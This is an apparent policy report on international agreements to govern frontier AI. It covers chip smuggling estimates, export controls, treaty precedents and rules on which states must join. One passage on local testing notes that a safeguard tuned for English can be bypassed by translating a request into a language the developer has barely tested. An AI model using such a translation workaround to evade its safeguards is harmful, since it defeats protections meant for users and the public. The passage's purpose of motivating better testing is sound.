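1. For diversion, it listed chips that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption that investigators had probably found only about a quarter of the smuggling. The median result was 530,000.
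2. For resale, it multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers had brought in without a dealer. The median was 700,000.
3. It repeated both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain quantities and took a weighted average, giving more weight to diversion because the evidence included specific court cases.

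The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI guessed that a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper limit). For the same amount of detected smuggling, a 10% rate would mean eight times as much smuggling in total as an 80% rate.

Two cases also make up almost 90% of the diverted or missing chips on the list. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, but explicitly placed only $510 million of it in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia later found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI thinks it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

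The think tank CNAS (2025) earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for the same year, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so the two estimates aren't independent. Trade records are a better check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found a pattern of diversion in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

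A state on a smuggling route can help close gaps like the one in the Malaysian data by comparing its customs records with its neighbors' and checking that imported chips are still where the importer said they would be. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States asked Malaysia early in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia set up a task force and planned stricter rules. This evidently didn't satisfy the United States, whose November 2026 rule added license requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

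States on these routes earn money from the trade and bear little of the harm, so they too need a binding duty. Smugglers can also switch to a country with weaker customs checks, so no fixed list of states will be enough for long. Better tracking might reduce the number of states needed. Belfield suggests giving each chip an identity number and having it respond to a timed signal. A reply that took too long would show that someone had moved the chip.

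All these estimates concern smuggling into China, a capable state. They show that smugglers get chips past export controls, but not how many chips a third state could obtain under a US–China agreement. Reselling controlled chips is currently legal in China, so China could help a great deal by banning the trade, which it would have less reason to tolerate as a member.

### Use: markets, incidents and local tests

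States without a frontier developer still buy AI services. The MIRI team proposes banning imports of these services from countries outside an agreement, so that careless developers cannot undercut careful ones. Only a few large markets would need to take part, but the ban would need binding law, because a government that blocks a popular model puts its own companies at a disadvantage and will want other governments to block it too.

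The EU has had mixed success in influencing AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries adopt the EU's rules, has not appeared in AI. Yet most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which supports the idea that a large market can influence developers. Small states that depend on foreign models have much less power, and Chatham House finds that many of them care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it.

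States can report AI incidents without such coordination. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), covers the Malaysian training case, which newspapers had already reported. Governments could add cases that only their hospitals, banks or police know about.

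These states could also test models in local languages and with local systems, such as the software that runs a power grid. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a language its developer has barely tested. An attacker in any country could then get around the safeguard by translating a request into that language and translating the answer back.

The Paris design suits this work better than it suits any of the other functions. Each state knows different languages and systems, so it makes sense for each to choose its own contribution. If one state does nothing, the others' reports are still useful.

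### Consent: a claim to a say

An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, but almost none of them have any influence over the companies that might cause it. According to a common principle in democratic theory, people should have some say in decisions that affect them. On this view, the states that can train frontier models should not decide alone how much risk everyone else has to accept. This is a claim about fairness, so it applies even to states that have little compute and whose help would not make an agreement more effective.

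States without frontier developers have a stronger claim to object when others develop dangerous models than when others agree to stop. If the United States and China agreed only to take less risk, they would have little need for Kenya's permission. But an agreement would usually also permit some development and might deny chips to other states. States outside it could fairly object that two governments had decided what level of danger was acceptable and who got the benefits.

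States without frontier developers could have a say through a seat in the discussions, access to test results and a right to an explanation before the capable states raise a limit. This wouldn't have to include a veto, which would let any one government block restraint as well as development. Every state would need these rights without having to make a pledge to earn them. The capable states' duty to provide them would have to be binding, since they could otherwise stop consulting whenever it became inconvenient.

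### Could the excluded states build their own frontier models?

Exclusion might also push states into building the kind of AI an agreement is meant to restrain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers and policy experts, argues that middle-sized economies have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the suppliers can cut them off, copy their data or set unfair terms. If they avoid those models, they fall behind economically and militarily. The blueprint proposes that they instead pool chips, researchers and data to train frontier models together.

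Pooling the cost of training a model makes economic sense because that cost is the same however many countries use the result. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Once the model is trained, each country can run it on its own computers.

Events in 2026 made the fear of dependence more credible. On June 2, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, NATO and other organizations access to Claude Mythos 5, which can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*). The department lifted the order on July 1.

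The blueprint's feasibility claims are weaker, especially on cost. It projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion by 2028. As its notes acknowledge, these figures cover one run and one cluster, whereas a frontier developer has to keep paying for experiments and new models. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Since the blueprint, Europe's plans have grown from five gigafactories to seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua in November 2026. That is still less than OpenAI's expected computing spending for one year.

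Five gigafactories would have at least 500,000 chips between them by 2027. Even if each chip were worth two H100s, the gigafactories together would have less compute than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had at the end of 2025. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both worked on the blueprint, concede that Europe has about a tenth as much compute as the United States and will probably remain far behind through 2030. New methods let data centers in different countries work on the same training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising ones at the scale of the largest frontier models.

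The partnership would also depend on American chips. The blueprint's notes assume that it can keep buying them, but the US government could block the sales. If the partners included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, they could threaten to withhold the machines and memory that American chipmakers need, though carrying out the threat would hurt both sides.

The blueprint's claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries years ago for American companies, and the blueprint has no evidence of how many would return. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, which may make recruiting easier.

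A partnership could probably train a good model. A single gigafactory would need about a month to complete a training run as large as those for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Staying at the frontier would take much more money and political patience than the partners have shown so far. Excluding the partners could create a third capable actor, but that risk is modest for the next few years.

How much risk a new developer would add depends largely on whether it accepted the same limits as the others. In the earlier example, five developers with good safeguards had a total risk of 1.0%. A sixth with the same safeguards would raise that to 1.2%, and a sixth without them to 3.0%. The blueprint argues that a group of democracies would have reasons to be careful, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership would not automatically favor safety.

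Joining a safety agreement wouldn't by itself remove these states' reason to build their own models, because they most fear losing access. A binding promise not to cut them off, except in defined emergencies, would address that fear. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider access alone insufficient and also want influence over how developers train and test models.

### Belfield's chip agreement

Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade states to join. Members can withhold advanced chips from outsiders, which they can't do with a stable climate. The Secure Chips Agreement would use this power much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material.

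1. Each member regulates frontier training on its territory.
2. An international AI agency sets common safeguards and checks whether members follow them.
3. Members record who owns advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
4. Members refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any state that the agency has not found compliant. A state that later complies can buy them again.

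A state can't avoid the pressure for long by stockpiling chips, because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. The states that want many chips have the most to lose, and they could also do the most damage. A government with no interest in large data centers loses little by staying outside, but without those data centers it can't host a compute haven.

Harstad's model gives an idea of how valuable access to chips would have to be to keep states in an agreement. In the model, a deep agreement of four states fails because each member gains 1.5 units by leaving. A member would stay if leaving also meant losing access to chips worth more than 1.5 units. In a group of ten, a member would gain 31.5 units by leaving, so the chips would have to be worth 21 times as much.

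Belfield's plan would keep open membership and review from the Paris design, but not self-set pledges, since a state that wrote its own safeguards could write very weak ones and still claim its chips. Current American controls depend mainly on who the buyer is and where it is based, whereas under the plan even a state that Washington distrusts could gain access to chips by following the rules.

Some of Belfield's assumptions now look weaker. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that smuggling was "relatively small and insignificant", but Epoch AI later estimated that it accounted for about a third of China's compute. Belfield also assumed that compute would continue to drive progress and conceded that major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case. Such improvements have since reduced the number of chips needed for a given capability, so being refused chips is less of a setback.

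China is a larger problem. Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because of Chinese anger over export controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agreement would cover only one of the two capable states. China already can't legally buy the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would add nothing, though offering to restore access might interest Beijing.

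Each new member would receive more chips as a reward for joining. Frontier training also requires chips, so the agency would have to make sure that no member used them for a prohibited run. The MIRI team suggests offering access to computing clusters that the coalition supervises. Members could then use AI for medicine or industry without owning the hardware, but they would still depend on whoever ran the clusters, and the blueprint is meant to free them from that dependence.

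### The costs of including everyone

More members usually make agreement slower and the text weaker. Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus tends to reduce AI negotiations to the lowest common denominator, a criticism others had already made of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Technical rules can take even longer than political ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections, according to Belfield, while AI models can become outdated in a year.

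A larger group of states may prefer less restraint. By August 2026, 35 states had signed Pax Silica's separate statement on AI, ten more than had signed its supply-chain declaration. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is understandable for governments that want AI's benefits and have no frontier developers to worry about. If they all had an equal vote on training limits, they might well vote for looser ones.

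It is less clear that broad membership makes monitoring more expensive. Each new member with large data centers gives inspectors more sites to visit, but members would have to monitor those sites even if that government stayed out. The MIRI team points out that states outside the agreement are expensive to monitor, and that each member pays a larger share when there are fewer members. Monitoring a state that admits inspectors is cheaper than relying on satellites or espionage. States with no large data centers add almost nothing to the workload.

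The more serious difficulty is who receives the results. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to a model's confidential weights or training process. American companies also have secrets to protect. Both would be even more reluctant to accept checks if inspectors answered to 190 governments, any of which might leak what it learned.

Most of these drawbacks arise when every state negotiates the same text and receives the same information. States could instead accept duties that match their roles. Malaysia, for example, could agree to track chips and inspect data centers without voting on how the United States and China limit training. That would be faster, but it would give Malaysia obligations without a say in the risks its people face. The states that can train frontier models would probably have to offer it something in return.

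## Treaties on capabilities that few states hold, and rules for who must join

Governments negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and mining the Moon when only a few states could build the weapons, make the chemicals or reach the Moon. The four treaties below are open to every state, and their members negotiated the rules together. They are therefore evidence about wide membership but not about self-set pledges.

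| Treaty | Members | Who stayed out | Ratifications needed to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 198 | China and India at first; nobody now | 11, covering two-thirds of world consumption |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 191 | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea left | The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, plus 40 others |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 101 have joined or are joining | All nine nuclear-armed states | Any 50 |
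| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Fewer than 20 | The United States, Russia and China | Any 5 |

### Montreal's limits on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union produced most of them. Members first agreed to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it. They later agreed to a complete phase-out and have now eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty covers.

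The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later they also stopped importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. The treaty also discouraged members from exporting CFCs to non-members. Its text, in the copy from Britain's FCDO (1990), defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tons and sold 20 of them to a non-member had previously counted as consuming 80 tons, but now counted as consuming all 100.

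China and India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay to switch to other chemicals. This funding and the treaty's trade limits came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement, as the Montreal Protocol does.

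AI chips resemble CFCs in that a few producers could withhold them from outsiders. The comparison is weaker for AI models. Countries gave up little by switching from CFCs because refrigerators work just as well with other coolants, but a government that gives up a more capable model has no safer substitute offering the same advantage. Customs officers also can't stop someone from downloading a model. The Montreal Protocol is therefore useful evidence that trade limits could bring chip buyers into an agreement, but weaker evidence that they could persuade a frontier developer to stop.

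### Different duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members unequal duties. Five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

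India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. All four now have nuclear weapons. Even so, only nine countries have them, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but so do the American and Soviet alliances that protected many countries able to build their own weapons.

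The NPT shows that rivals can join the same treaty and that nearly every state may accept unequal duties. But its strictest duties fall on the states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers accepted no limit on their own arsenals, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. An agreement on frontier AI would have to put the strictest duties on the states that can already train the models, since the danger comes from them. The NPT is thus a better model for keeping a third state from the AI frontier than for restraining the two states already there.

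The NPT also depended on slow diffusion. Making material for a bomb takes large plants and often years of work, so inspectors have time to notice, but a given level of AI capability spreads within months. A fixed cutoff date like the NPT's would also cause problems for an AI treaty. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it can join the NPT only by giving up its weapons, which it refuses to do. An AI treaty would need a way to move a state into the stricter category when one of its developers reached the frontier.

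### Two treaties without the capable states

The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further and bans the weapons for everyone. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the nine nuclear-armed states have not joined, and neither have the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Those allies of the United States rely on its nuclear weapons for protection.

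No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the ban. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time, but that change would be hard to measure when the ban has been in force for only five years. Members have made more progress on what they can do themselves. At their first review conference, in December 2026, they agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but postponed setting up a trust fund for them, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

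Of the AI pledges so far, the Call for Control is the most similar. Its 20 states, none with a frontier developer, could also help victims or share incident reports, but they can't limit what American and Chinese developers build.

The Moon Agreement has few members, and none of them can reach the Moon by itself. India and France signed it but never ratified it. The agreement declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and calls for an international system to manage them once mining becomes feasible, but it has had almost no effect on the leading space powers. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract in space, and more than 50 states have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which also allow mining.

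The United States and the Soviet Union had already joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. That treaty protected each from the other, while the Moon Agreement mainly asked them to share a future advantage. Similarly, states that can train frontier models might each gain from the others' restraint under an AI agreement that limited dangerous training, but they would have much less reason to join one that mostly required them to share their models or profits.

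### How a treaty takes effect

The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement each needed five ratifications to take effect. Any five would do for the Moon Agreement, but the Outer Space Treaty's five had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. That requirement kept the treaty from binding anyone until all three had ratified it, though it didn't make them join.

This kind of condition, called an entry-into-force rule, protects the first states to ratify. A government may accept a limit only if its rivals do too, and it can ratify early with little risk if the limit doesn't bind it until enough others have ratified. The rule has to specify whose participation is enough, and three treaties did this in different ways.

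- The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it.
- The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. It took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date the treaty allowed.
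- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) needs all of 44 named states. It is still not in force.

The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol each required a minimum number of states, together accounting for a minimum share of the problem, to join before the treaty took effect. The minimum number prevents a few large states from bringing a supposedly global treaty into force by themselves, and the minimum share prevents many small states from doing so without the large ones. A share rule can work well when the problem is spread among many states. Under the Paris threshold of 55% of emissions, a state could block the treaty alone only if it produced more than 45% of emissions, and no state did.

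Refusals can make the remaining states more powerful, however. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, the others had 64%, or only 47% without Russia. Russia could then block the protocol by itself, so it was able to hold out for favors.

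### The share rule applied to AI

The same rule gives odd results for AI, because one state has so much of the compute. Suppose an agreement needs members with at least T% of the world's AI compute. A state with a share of s% can block it alone if everyone else together has too little:

100 − s < T.

The United States hosts 72% of AI compute, China 10% and the rest of the world 18%. The United States can therefore block any agreement that requires its members to host more than 28% of compute, but China can block only those that require more than 90%.

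| Threshold | Who would be enough | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (as in Paris) | The United States | The United States |
| Two-thirds (as in Montreal) | The United States | The United States |
| 80% | The United States, with either China or other states holding 8% | The United States |
| 85% | The United States and other states holding 13%, or both capable states and others holding 3% | The United States |
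| 91% | The United States, China and other states holding 9% | The United States and China |

Copying the Paris rule exactly would also require 55 parties. The United States and 54 states with no frontier developer could meet both conditions. The agreement would then bind the United States but not China, which is the outcome an American government would want the rule to prevent.

A threshold above 90% would make China necessary. At 91%, however, the agreement would also need states with half of the compute outside the United States and China, even if none of those states could train a frontier model. A group of them could hold up an agreement that both capable states had already accepted. Any threshold that requires both the United States and China also requires some of the others.

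Measuring AI compute by ownership makes this worse, because Chinese companies own just over 5% of it, so only a threshold of almost 95% would make China's participation necessary. If negotiators counted leading developers instead, the United States would have six of the eleven, or 54.5%, and China 45.5%. A 55% rule would then require both states, but one more American developer would raise the American share to 58%, and the rule would no longer require China.

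The figures also go out of date quickly. The Montreal Protocol used consumption figures for 1986, less than three years before it took effect. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips that exist in a base year will provide only about 6% of total compute three years later. A state could acquire a large fleet of chips after the base year and still have no weight under the rule.

### Naming the states that must join

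An agreement could instead name the states that must ratify it before it takes effect, such as the United States and China, regardless of how many chips each has. But any named state could then block it by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect because some of the 44 states it names have not ratified it.

Its list covers 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s, from the United States to Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nine of them have not ratified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports that Tonga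 became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. Because Tonga is not on the list, its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

Each listed state has a veto, and the risk of failure rises quickly with the length of the list. If every state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about 10%. For two states it would be about 90%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a state may wait for its rival to ratify, but a longer list also contains more pairs of rivals.

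The length of the list is only part of the test ban's problem. Seven of the nine listed states that have not ratified have nuclear weapons, so a list of only the nuclear-armed states would also have kept the treaty from taking effect. A rule requiring ratification by any 50 or 100 states would have brought the treaty into force years ago, but without most of the states whose tests it was meant to stop.

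The test ban treaty has had an effect even though it is not in force. At the end of 2025 its organization had 325 staff and 293 certified monitoring stations, out of a planned 321. *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) recounts that the pause in testing has largely held. The only states known to have tested a nuclear weapon since the treaty opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed. That may be because signing discourages testing, or because governments that planned to test refused to sign.

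The pause in testing is less secure than a binding treaty would make it. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it is in force. Its members can hold conferences about the delay, which, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, examine how far states have met the requirements for entry into force. The conferences can't remove a state from the list.

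Requiring the United States and China by name to join an AI treaty before it takes effect would create few new problems. Each already has a practical veto, since neither is likely to accept a strict limit on its developers while the other has none. The NPT offers a useful compromise, because its rule required three named states and any 40 others to join. France and China, which were not named, didn't join until 1992. If the rule had named all five nuclear powers, the treaty might have taken effect 22 years later than it did.

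A list of developers would be riskier if the companies themselves had to agree. If it included the eleven current leaders, a single company such as SpaceXAI or Xiaomi could block an agreement that both governments wanted. The treaty should instead require ratification by the states with authority over those developers, which again gives two vetoes. It could also define a frontier developer by what its models can do, so that the rules would cover new developers without a new treaty. But the list of states that must ratify should be fixed on the day the agreement opens for signature. Otherwise, a third state could gain a veto by reaching the frontier before the agreement takes effect.

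### Starting with the United States and China

One proposal is for the two capable states to reach an agreement first, and the argument for this is stronger for AI than for climate. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* says a climate agreement between these two alone would probably be insufficient, because other countries produce more than half of global emissions. In AI, the two have 82% of the compute and all the leading developers. Scholefield and colleagues also think an effective AI treaty would have to include both.

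Supporters can point to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how START I let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain sites of the other, where they could check every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. The two rivals accepted a joint limit and intrusive inspections without any other state taking part.

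These treaties were also fragile. Russia halted inspections under the last of them, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The United States had already left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. American officials also complained that China was building such missiles without any limit. An agreement between two states can fail because they quarrel over something else or because a third state develops the same capability.

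Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to the focus on two countries. Turbov analyzed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found that the bodies were converging on similar goals by different methods. On transparency, for example, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN requires that people know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific group APEC emphasizes keeping final authority with human officials. Turbov argues that a network of such bodies can survive a breakdown in relations between any two powers.

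This is a good argument for cooperating on how countries use AI and on misuse by groups with modest resources. It applies less to frontier training, because a government could achieve all the shared goals, such as data protection, jobs and health care, without limiting what a developer builds.

### Starting with the democracies

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would instead begin with a coalition of democracies. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression.

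Amodei's main reason is the power that a lead in AI could give a country. He compares a country facing a rival whose AI is three years ahead to a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI could also make dictatorships permanent, it would matter a great deal which countries led. The coalition would start with states that already share its values. The benefits of membership would attract others, and the coalition would gradually admit those that met its standards. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it didn't, democracies would be best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

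In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that the dangers Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition's borders, so verification has to cover risks outside a circle of trusted states as well as within it. Ryan also thinks rules will lack the legitimacy they need if the people expected to follow them had no part in writing them. Ryan points out that the NPT and its inspections included rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next major advance.

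Ryan's point about verification is strong where China is concerned. A coalition without China would leave five of the eleven leading developers unrestrained. It might also make the race more dangerous, because members would be trying to win it as well as make it safer, and in the race model greater enmity leads to less caution. Amodei could answer that chip controls would slow the excluded developers and give members time for more testing. That depends on how large a lead the controls produce, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

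The nuclear precedent supports including rivals more than it supports starting with every state. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the NPT between them before most states joined. Broad membership also doesn't guarantee verification. The Biological Weapons Convention is open to all states but has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program while a member. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the program. Ryan acknowledges that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, ending a decade of talks. One American concern was that inspectors would learn companies' secrets. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing inspections early.

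### Binding treaties open to everyone

Two other proposals would open membership to all states but replace the pledges that each state sets for itself with common rules. The stricter is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. On that view, a single developer anywhere would be enough to cause disaster, so the treaty has to stop non-members too.

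Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the Californian and New York laws. They would also have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so an undeclared cluster within the limit would be far too slow for frontier training.

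Outsiders would face increasing pressure:

1. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them.
2. If there were credible evidence that an outsider was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets or refuse visas.
3. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the outsider's AI facilities, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

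A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards if it resumed dangerous work. These terms make leaving much harder than Finke's four months' notice does. But a state outside the treaty has not agreed to tolerate an attack, and the treaty cannot take away its right to defend itself. Members might be able to carry out the threat against a small state, but attacking the United States or China could mean war with a nuclear power. So although the plan is open to every state, in practice it needs both of them as members from the start.

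The draft has no article on entry into force. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty without one takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, unless they arrange otherwise. If 190 states took part in the talks, any one of them could keep the treaty from taking effect. A rule naming the United States and China as states that must join before it takes effect would fix this.

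The distribution of votes could be harder to settle. A 15-member council would give permanent seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, three of which have no frontier developer. Ten members would be enough for a meeting, and a simple majority of those voting could change the training limit, so six states could raise or lower it against the wishes of both capable states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a more suitable criterion for its board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. An AI council could reserve seats in a similar way and require both capable states to agree before the limit could be raised.

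Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the models and of their own security and management. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model during development. The treaty is called conditional because member states would have to make a developer pause if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

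Scholefield and colleagues discuss a plan by Robert Trager and others to encourage states to join. An international organization would certify states that enforce its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, other countries would have a strong reason to follow, since they would otherwise lose access to most leading models.

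The treaty's weak point is who carries out the audits. The most thorough audits require access to a model's inner workings, which governments may grant only to their own institutes. In that case, both states would be under the same limit, but each would largely review its own compliance. The United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's judgment that Moonshot's next model was safe, and China would have to accept an American institute's judgment of OpenAI's.

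### A small core inside a wide agreement

Negotiators don't have to choose one membership for everything. They could write a broad agreement and attach stricter ones, called protocols, that only some of its members join. For AI, this might work as follows:

1. Any state can join the outer agreement. Each writes its own pledge on matters such as incident reporting and local testing. In return it gets test results and a right to be consulted. A modest number of ratifications brings this agreement into force.
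2. States that make chips, host large data centers or lie on smuggling routes join a protocol with binding duties for those roles.
3. The United States and China join a core protocol, with a common limit on their developers and inspections by each other or by a body both accept. It takes effect once both have ratified it, whether or not the outer agreement is ready. Any state that later hosts a frontier developer has to join as well, or it loses access to advanced chips.

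Only the outer agreement would keep the self-set pledges of the Paris design. The core would keep review but make it much stricter.

Tobacco control offers a precedent for the structure. By January 2021, 181 states and the European Union had joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, but only 62 parties had joined its protocol on illicit trade, according to *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century*. The parties adopted the protocol in 2012, and it took six years to enter into force, as *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* recounts. The two-thirds of treaty parties that had not joined the stricter protocol could remain members in good standing.

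With AI, the United States or China might likewise join the outer agreement, publish an easy pledge and never ratify the core. The United States did something similar on climate when it joined the 1992 convention but refused to ratify Kyoto. A wide agreement could even make this easier, because a government could answer critics by pointing to its membership. Starting talks on the core first would reduce this danger. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons*, which considers a treaty on drug-resistant infections, suggests that a small group can commit to more ambitious goals but may lack legitimacy, so it should stay open to others.

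The layers would also need separate voting rules. If the outer agreement worked by consensus and had authority over the core, any member could block an urgent change. Wasil and colleagues describe this problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls by consensus. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. But if the layers were too separate, states outside the core would have only a right to be consulted, and the core could overrule them.

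Other states may grow resentful if the core members don't keep their commitments. The nuclear powers' slow progress on the disarmament they had promised in the NPT was one reason other states negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. States that had agreed to track chips and inspect data centers for an AI core could similarly lose patience if the United States and China kept raising their own limit. Unlike the non-nuclear states, some of them could respond by withholding parts that the capable states need to make chips.

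The core could also collapse while the outer agreement survived, much as New START expired while the NPT continued. The remaining members could keep collecting incident reports and monitoring the chip trade. That would preserve some of the reporting and monitoring needed for a second attempt at a core agreement, but in the meantime the outer agreement would not stop either capable state from training any model it liked.
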